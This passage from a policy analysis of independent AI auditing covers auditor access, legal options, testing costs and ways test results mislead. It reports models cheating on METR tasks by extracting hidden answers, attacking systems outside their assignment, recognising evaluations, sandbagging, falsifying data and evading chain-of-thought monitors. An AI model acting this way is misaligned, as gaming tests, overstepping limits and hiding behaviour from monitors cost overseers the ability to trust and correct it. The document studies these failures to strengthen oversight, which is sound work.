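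OpenAI fired three safety employees before it announced the programme. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason involved inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three now say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

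OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

This is a good defence of the programme as a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the pledge. An employee working on safety could normally ask a colleague a question without prior approval. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

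The assessments could still produce valuable evidence. Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it has access to, although OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than auditing. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

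The new terms are at least better than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Reuters reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, so readers would have been unable to tell a minor cut from a major one.

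### What the law could add

All of these rights come from agreements with the developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in September 2026, doesn't change this because it is voluntary. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR, but the one-page accord leaves open how they should conduct the reviews. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If so, a company can fulfil the accord while giving much less access than Altman promised.

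California's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53. Two other Californian proposals from 2025 deal with the auditors. In its original form, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any that did the job badly. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage.

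Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's more modest AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Regulators would know who the auditors are, and complaints could reveal a pattern that one client wouldn't notice. But a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list, whether auditors had to enrol or be licensed.

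A law could protect auditors' rights to interview employees in private, to disclose that a report has been redacted, and to send the regulator the full text even when the public sees a shorter version. It could also require developers to tell the regulator about every audit they start, including those they cancel, so that they couldn't hide an unfavourable one.

A ban on rewards for favourable findings would need careful drafting. The researchers' letter rules out any payment that depends on what an evaluator finds. This would stop developers from paying for favourable findings, but a broad version of the rule could also forbid the extra pay for accuracy that Gujarat's auditors received. The law should allow a regulator to reward an auditor for accuracy, whether or not the findings are favourable.

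### Private auditors, insurers or public examiners

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues for licensed private auditors. Governments would license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving the outcomes governments set. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how this question is settled, but the argument is good. Private firms can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change their methods faster than a government agency can. The state would keep some control because a firm couldn't stay in business without its licence.

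If developers choose their auditors, however, auditors will also compete to be lenient. SB 813 could have made this worse, because protection from lawsuits would have made a certificate more valuable to a developer with a risky model. A regulator could largely remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on developers, much as in Gujarat. The proposal would then lose some of the competition that makes it attractive, although auditors could still compete on accuracy.

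Insurance gives a private company a more direct reason to look for bad news. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues for stronger liability for AI harms and for requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses money, so it should want a thorough inspection before it sets a price. The developer might let the insurer see secrets it wouldn't show the public, and a regulator could treat a high premium as a warning without seeing those secrets.

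Like Grossman's warranties, though, insurance works poorly for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer only considers losses it might have to pay. If a policy covers up to $10 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, while society's is $1 billion. The premium would reflect about 1 per cent of society's expected loss. Insurers also usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst harms from AI. Insurance is more promising for break-ins and other losses that happen fairly often.

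The case for public examiners is that they don't depend on developers for business and can see across the whole industry. If three companies have had similar failures, an examiner with access to all of them could notice the pattern, while each company's private auditor might have to keep its client's failure secret. Governments can also give examiners legal powers that a private contract can't guarantee. Stein and colleagues, who studied audits in other high-risk industries, concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical evaluations. They thought this might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States.

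Public auditors also need the power to get access to models. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Institute had the expertise and no commercial reason to please OpenAI, yet the public still had to rely on the company's word about the final version. The European Commission's power to request access to a model could prevent this kind of gap, if the Commission has enough skilled staff to use it.

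Governments can also have reasons to avoid bad news. A government that has promoted a national AI industry may not want to publish a finding that would delay a release, and its examiners may find it hard to overrule their superiors. Private auditors with a protected right to publish would be a useful check on governments.

For most testing, a sensible compromise would be for the regulator to assign and pay private auditors. There is some evidence from Gujarat that this can work, and the government wouldn't have to hire enough specialists to staff a laboratory. Public examiners would still need to repeat a sample of the tests, because the regulator would otherwise have little idea which auditors to trust. The examiners should probably also handle the most sensitive evidence, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, because a private auditor might be unable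 to publish enough for anyone else to check its conclusion.

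## What evidence costs and how much a regulator can afford to check

A regulator that pays auditors or repeats some of their tests has to decide how much testing to pay for. For a claim about a rare failure, the amount depends mainly on how rare the developer says the failure is.

### How many runs a claim needs

If an agent takes a forbidden action in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no forbidden action in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So an auditor that sees no forbidden action in n runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

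Under the rule, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of 1 in a million needs about 3 million. The table prices these tests at two assumed costs per run. These roughly match the median and highest costs per task that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost at $3 a run | Cost at $30 a run |
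|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $9 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $9 billion | $90 billion |

A regulator could probably afford to run the first test on every major model and the second only occasionally, but nobody could afford the third. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that most of a program is correct and test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) analyses this approach. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a frontier model.

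Even the first row is optimistic, because a developer can fail the test when its claim is true. If the real rate is 1 in 2,000, half what the developer claims, the agent will still take at least one forbidden action in 3,000 runs about 78 per cent of the time. The auditor can allow a few forbidden actions, but then it needs more runs. With 20,000 runs, it could accept the claim if 12 or fewer included a forbidden action. An agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 about 79 per cent. At $3 a run, this test costs $60,000.

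The runs may also be less independent than they look. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If the tasks come in groups of 25 and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor should divide the number of runs by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones.

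Kaur also examined eight widely used test suites and found that the largest had 2,100 prompts. A perfect result on it would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700, and only for prompts like those in the suite. When Kaur compared two suites of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries, the suites' prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled the queries. A clean result gives little evidence about situations the test left out, though the comparison doesn't show that the suites are unlike real attacks, since most users aren't attackers.

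### Getting more from each run

An auditor can save a lot of money by using a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers can get a harmful answer from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much, if each prompt drew a harmful answer from a dangerous model 1 time in 1,000 and from an acceptable one half as often.

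These success rates are only illustrations. To measure the 90 per cent, the team would have to try its methods on a model it knew to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models for this purpose but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

An auditor can also divide a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one. If the agent fails all of about 29 runs at a stage, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of passing that stage is below 1 in 10. If this happens at every stage of a four-stage task, the chance of passing all four in a row is below 1 in 10,000. This takes 116 short runs, while establishing the same limit by testing the whole task would take about 30,000 long ones.

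A real agent may try many times, and it may keep its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what regulators could conclude if an agent failed all ten test runs at each of four stages of a task. The target is 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results meet that target for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, they meet it for only 10 attempts. An attacker who gains a foothold in a network often keeps it, so the limit of 10 may be closer to what applies in a real break-in.

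Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this. To rely on the savings, an auditor would therefore have to support the assumption with other evidence.

### What tests cost in practice

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running models on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer.

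Regulators can therefore recheck last year's abilities cheaply, while tests of the newest models get more expensive. A test that costs $10,000 today would cost $90,000 in two years at the lower rate and about $3.2 million at the higher one. These projections are unreliable because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark in the study.

Researchers already skip some tests because of the price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on shared benchmarks, left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one set of web tasks because the expected cost was about $20,000. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating everything eight times to see how consistent the agents were would have cost about $320,000.

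Some ways of cutting these costs suit companies better than regulators. Ndzomga found that evaluators could drop 44 to 70 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and still rank agents in nearly the same order. However, the smaller set was much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, which a regulator needs to check a claimed rate. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a method for predicting a run's outcome partway through and stopping there. This saves money on tests of ability, but an auditor looking for a rare forbidden action could miss one that would have come later in the run.

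Auditors also run out of time. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share one connection to it, with a cap on use. At 1,000 runs a day, an auditor could check a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in three days, but checking a rate of 1 in a million would take more than eight years.

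Good test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version of one difficult hacking test would require buying information about serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

Testing whether an agent can match skilled people on a long task requires paying skilled people to do it. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, includes 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost up to about $57,000. If each task took a month of work, or 160 hours, the same number of attempts would cost about $1.1 million.

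These costs affect both how much testing a regulator can buy and who should do it. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where compliance was costly to verify. They recommend paying for AI audits with both public money and industry fees.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The most expensive evidence comes from experiments on what people can do with a model's help. The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a virus.

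Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

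Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are reasonably compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

A regulator therefore can't use this result to rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success. The researchers had assumed, when planning the trial, that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect close to a doubling. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from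 6.6 per cent.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

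Participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $450,000. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session and caution that the trial may be a poor guide to the worst that frontier models could do. A regulator judging a late-2026 model would have to guess how much more it could help than the models tested. The trial also didn't include buying materials or setting up a laboratory, so it can't show how likely a novice is to complete the whole project.

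### Choosing which claims to check

Because thorough checks cost so much, a regulator has to choose which claims to check. Economists call this problem costly verification. In 1979, Robert Townsend analysed a lender who can't see how much a borrower's business has earned without paying to find out. If the lender can't check at random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower repays a fixed amount, and the lender checks only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The lender doesn't need to check reports of high earnings because the borrower gains nothing by overstating them.

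A developer that reports that its model has a dangerous ability and accepts expensive safeguards has little reason to lie. A regulator should therefore spend its money checking developers that say their models don't need those safeguards.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied how an official who can't impose fines should award a prize to one of several candidates. The official can pay to check each candidate's claim about how much they deserve it. The best rule names a favoured candidate, who gets the prize without a check unless another candidate makes a strong enough claim. In that case, the official checks the claim that is strongest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and awards that candidate the prize if the claim is true. A regulator could similarly restrict every new model by default and check only claims that would justify lifting the restrictions if true.

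If the regulator can fine developers, it can check some claims at random and rely on the fine to deter lies about the rest. Suppose a developer gains G from a false claim. The regulator checks the claim with probability q, a check detects the falsehood with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty F. On average, the lie earns G − q × d × F, so it doesn't pay if

q × d × F ≥ G.

If a developer gains $100 million from a false claim, the penalty is $1 billion and a check detects a false claim half the time, the probability of a check, q, must be at least 100 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 to deter the developer. The regulator therefore has to check at least one claim in five, and the developer mustn't be able to predict which.

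A check that works half the time can require few runs. Suppose a developer claims that its agent takes a forbidden action in 1 in 1,000 runs but knows the true rate is 1 in 100. An auditor who runs the agent 69 times has a 50 per cent chance of seeing a forbidden action. Checking one claim in five this way takes about 14 runs per claim on average, compared with 3,000 to establish the claimed rate.

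An honest developer whose agent really does average one forbidden action per 1,000 runs would also fail this check about 7 per cent of the time, so one forbidden action can't justify a $1 billion fine. It should lead to a longer test. In 3,000 further runs, the dishonest developer's agent would take about 30 forbidden actions and the honest developer's about 3, so the auditor could easily tell them apart.

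Deterring a developer from lying costs less than proving its figure is right, because deterrence only has to make lying unprofitable. It doesn't work on a developer that sincerely believes a wrong figure, and it works less well against smaller exaggerations. If the true rate is 1 in 500, the 69 runs will reveal a forbidden action only about 13 per cent of the time.

The regulator also has to keep checking after the policy succeeds. If nobody lies, the checks find nothing, and legislators may decide they are a waste of money. A law that set a minimum rate of checks would help keep them going.

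### When the fine is smaller than the gain

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $100 million from one violation would lose only 1 per cent of that gain even if California checked every claim and caught every lie, so hiring more auditors wouldn't raise the penalty enough. A court might count one false claim as several violations, but if California checked one claim in five and detected half the lies in those it checked, the court would have to count 1,000 violations for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

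The European Union's maximum fine is a much stronger deterrent. The Commission would have to check one claim in three to deter the company with $20 billion in turnover, whose largest possible fine is $600 million. But a company racing to release a model first might gain far more than $100 million, and a small developer might go bankrupt before it paid a large fine.

Regulators can threaten to suspend a model as well as fine its developer. If a model earns $10 million a day, a 100-day suspension costs its developer as much as a $1 billion fine. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's availability may therefore be a stronger deterrent than its fines. Lawsuits and lost customers can also deter a developer in California from lying, but only if someone exposes the lie.

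### Using AI to check AI

AI tools may make much of this work cheaper. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. This would answer the common objection that regulation favours large companies, which can afford more compliance staff.

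A trigger seems sensible for routine paperwork but is riskier for tests of dangerous abilities, because models good enough to run those tests cheaply may already have the abilities. Some costs would also remain. For example, AI can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial to one day or replace the people in a test that compares a model with human experts.

O'Keefe and Frazier also think automated compliance works best if regulators automate their own work. Suppose a developer gives a regulator the logs of a million runs, 100 of which contain a forbidden action. At ten minutes per log, people would need about 167,000 hours to read them all. A tool that flags 90 per cent of the logs with forbidden actions, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, would leave about 10,100 to read. That would take about 1,700 hours, which is about a year's work for one person.

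But the regulator has to know that the tool catches 90 per cent. The AI agents that read logs for METR's investigators at OpenAI were often unreliable, and a tool built on a model similar to the one under test may also miss the same things that model would miss.

Having people read a random sample of the logs that the tool passed is a weak safeguard when violations are rare. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, then by the rule of three they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the passed logs contain a forbidden action. With about 990,000 passed logs, the tool could still have missed hundreds.

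Planting known violations in the logs is a more efficient test. If the tool finds all 300 planted violations, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 violations of that kind. Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if an agent has tried to hide them. The regulator would also need to repeat the test whenever someone updated the model behind the tool.

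## How test results can be made to mislead

A clean test result can misrepresent a system even when the auditor has done enough runs. The developer may have trained the model on the test, the test's designer may have left a flaw in the scoring, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Any of these can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A regulator has to consider intent before punishing a company, but an inflated score is just as misleading when it is accidental.

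### Training for the test and swapping the model

A developer that knows a test's questions can train its model on them, or on very similar ones. The score then improves more than the ability or tendency the test is meant to measure. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, which includes published tests and discussions of them.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because exposure to old flaws during training might have affected the results, OpenAI also tested Astra on two new benchmarks, including an internal version of ExploitBench for June to August 2026. New questions solve this problem only until they also enter the training data.

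Tests of tendencies are harder to refresh, because a developer that discovers a failure will naturally train against it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will attack systems outside its assignment. According to OpenAI, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a big improvement if Astra has learned to respect limits in general, but a much smaller one if it has only learned to respect them in situations like the breach.

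OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training and which tests the company had built afterwards. It also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Developers can check for this by keeping part of a test out of training. In one set of attacks on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. If Astra had done much worse on that half, it would have suggested that the model had only learned to resist familiar attacks. A regulator could go further by keeping its own tests secret.

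A developer can also give testers a different system from the one it releases. A dishonest company might do this to hide a problem, but it can also happen because of ordinary scheduling. METR tested the final checkpoint of Sol, while Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That version probably differed little from the final one, but even a small late change could matter when the failure rate is as low as 1 in 1,000. Swapping individual answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, is a more elaborate way to misrepresent the system.

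Sometimes the developer discloses that the tested system differs from the product and has a good reason for the difference. OpenAI runs many of the tests in its system cards without the product's wider safeguards, to see how the model behaves by itself. The results probably make the model look more dangerous than the product customers use, but they are still informative if the regulator can get proof of which version and settings the tester used.

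### Flaws in the test

A test's scoring method can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that HealthBench, a test of medical answers, can reward length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria. GPT-5.1 got a slightly higher raw score than GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers were about 45 per cent longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 was well behind, 50.9 to 57.7.

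The choice of prompts can also favour a new model. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 1 per cent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the designer tests both models only on prompts that the older model failed, the older model will fail every prompt and the newer one about 1 per cent of them. The newer model will look 100 times safer even though the two are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in the Astra card, saying that earlier models' lower scores on one set of attacks are expected because the attacks were designed to defeat those models.

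Small changes in the instructions can matter even more. In one version of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests, the instructions did not mention internet access, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the Institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Both results may be accurate, but a regulator that saw only the second would underestimate the risk from users who write careless instructions.

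Most tests of dangerous abilities use a safer task as a substitute for the real one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a low score on the substitute is reassuring only if a model needs the skill it tests to do the dangerous task. Experts can often judge this when the concern is misuse by people, because they know what human attackers would try. This is much harder to judge when the concern is an AI system acting alone, because the system may find a route nobody considered.

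Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify assumptions like this one, and outside experts to review them. They argue that development should stop if the justification is inadequate. Publishing, justifying and reviewing the assumptions would be a small burden on developers and would let regulators see where a safety case is weak. The requirement to stop would be very demanding, since Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions.

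### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also exploit a flaw in a test, as METR found when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

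METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

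| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Its ability is probably overestimated if cheating counts as success, since a model can find the answer without being able to do the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

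METR, the independent evaluator, doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. Lawmakers who want to use such a measure should decide how to score cheating before they see the results. They should also treat the cheating as a finding about the model's tendencies, although METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

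### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to look for it in the model's chain of thought. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2025. Apollo found that in tests for scheming (covert action by a model against its developers), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

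Apollo's 2026 tests of Astra found stated awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. The percentages for Claude and Astra come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

These counts miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or real use (333), using the questions that worked best for each model. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

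A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and it may lie about what it has noticed. Measurements of this ability are also biased. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every model that judged the replies rated Claude's as more like real use, so a badly chosen set of transcripts could rank the models wrongly.

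### What models do when they recognise a test

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others that found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were in a test. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on simulated coding tasks is compatible with this. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57 per cent fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

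A model can also try to game a test and fail. Forkast reports that Sol tried this in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70 per cent of those samples it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring.

Recognizing a test can even make a model behave worse, because it may think that its actions have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified details that revealed the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the Institute's results overstate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their assignments in real incidents, so a mistaken belief that it is being tested can also make a model dangerous.

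An evaluator may reasonably decline to draw a conclusion from a test result. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data far less often than Sol did, in 17 of 10,000 runs compared with 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and often saw it mention evaluations. It said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Suppose the developer claims fewer than 1 forbidden action in 1,000 runs, and the agent completes 3,000 test runs without one. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only about 300 of those runs are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. By the rule of three, the auditor can conclude only that its failure rate in those cases is below about 1 per cent, a limit ten times higher than the one the developer claims.

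| Share of tests the agent recognises | Informative runs out of 3,000 | Upper limit on the failure rate elsewhere | Total clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | 0.2 per cent | 6,000 |
| 90 per cent | 300 | 1 per cent | 30,000 |
| 99 per cent | 30 | 10 per cent | 300,000 |

The auditor usually doesn't know which row applies. The number of runs in which the agent says it suspects a test is only a rough minimum, because the agent may recognise a test without saying so. The 300 runs in which the agent suspected nothing might also be mostly ones in which it had little reason to break the rule, because a routine bug fix looks like ordinary work, while a task with a password left conspicuously in view looks like a test.

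### Hidden underperformance

Tests of dangerous abilities can mislead if a model does worse than it could. Taylor and colleagues note that developers can cause this by mistake. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may teach it to give poor answers instead. The regulator would then underestimate the ability, just as it would if the model were underperforming on purpose.

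In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training restored the sandbagging models' performance only when it used correct answers from the test itself. Auditors can easily get these for a benchmark with an answer key, but they are much harder to get for open-ended tasks, such as planning a new kind of cyberattack, which are often the tasks that matter most to a regulator.

Developers also hope to catch sandbagging by reading a model's chain of thought, but this may be getting less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. These results mostly show what Astra can do when asked, and they aren't evidence that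 it sandbags unprompted.

In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra raises this concern because it misbehaves less in most of OpenAI's tests, and its chain of thought reveals less about the misbehaviour that remains. Astra may simply be safer, but METR had already warned that traditional testing before release can't settle such questions without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

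### The case against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that AI laws and policies increasingly depend on claims that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and lacks catastrophic abilities. Tests and attacks on safeguards show only what the model does while someone is testing it. A model that hides a dangerous objective throughout testing produces the same test results as one that never had it, so the results can't prove that the objective is absent.

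Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure its bias or robustness, but they object when regulators treat such tests as proof that something hidden is absent.

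Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is sound, and it resembles the economists' result that no rule can separate two situations in which the parties can show the same evidence. But it establishes less than the paper's title suggests, partly because laws often require less than proof. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish between satisfying a law and verifying the underlying claim, but they checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the original text.

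Tests can be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but takes a forbidden action in 1 per cent of the others. It would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a violation (0.99^300), so a clean result should make the regulator considerably less worried about an agent like this. If an agent recognises every test, however, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

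### What other evidence can add

Regulators can respond by making tests harder to recognise, by using data from real use, or by looking inside the model.

An auditor could buy an ordinary account and mix test tasks with genuine work, without telling the developer. This would make it hard for the developer to prepare for the test or supply a special version of the model. The model might still recognise the test tasks, because it is difficult to write an ordinary-looking task that tempts an agent to break a serious rule. An auditor could use a benchmark like Li and colleagues' to find out how recognisable its own tasks are. Ordinary accounts also give no access to models that the developer uses only internally.

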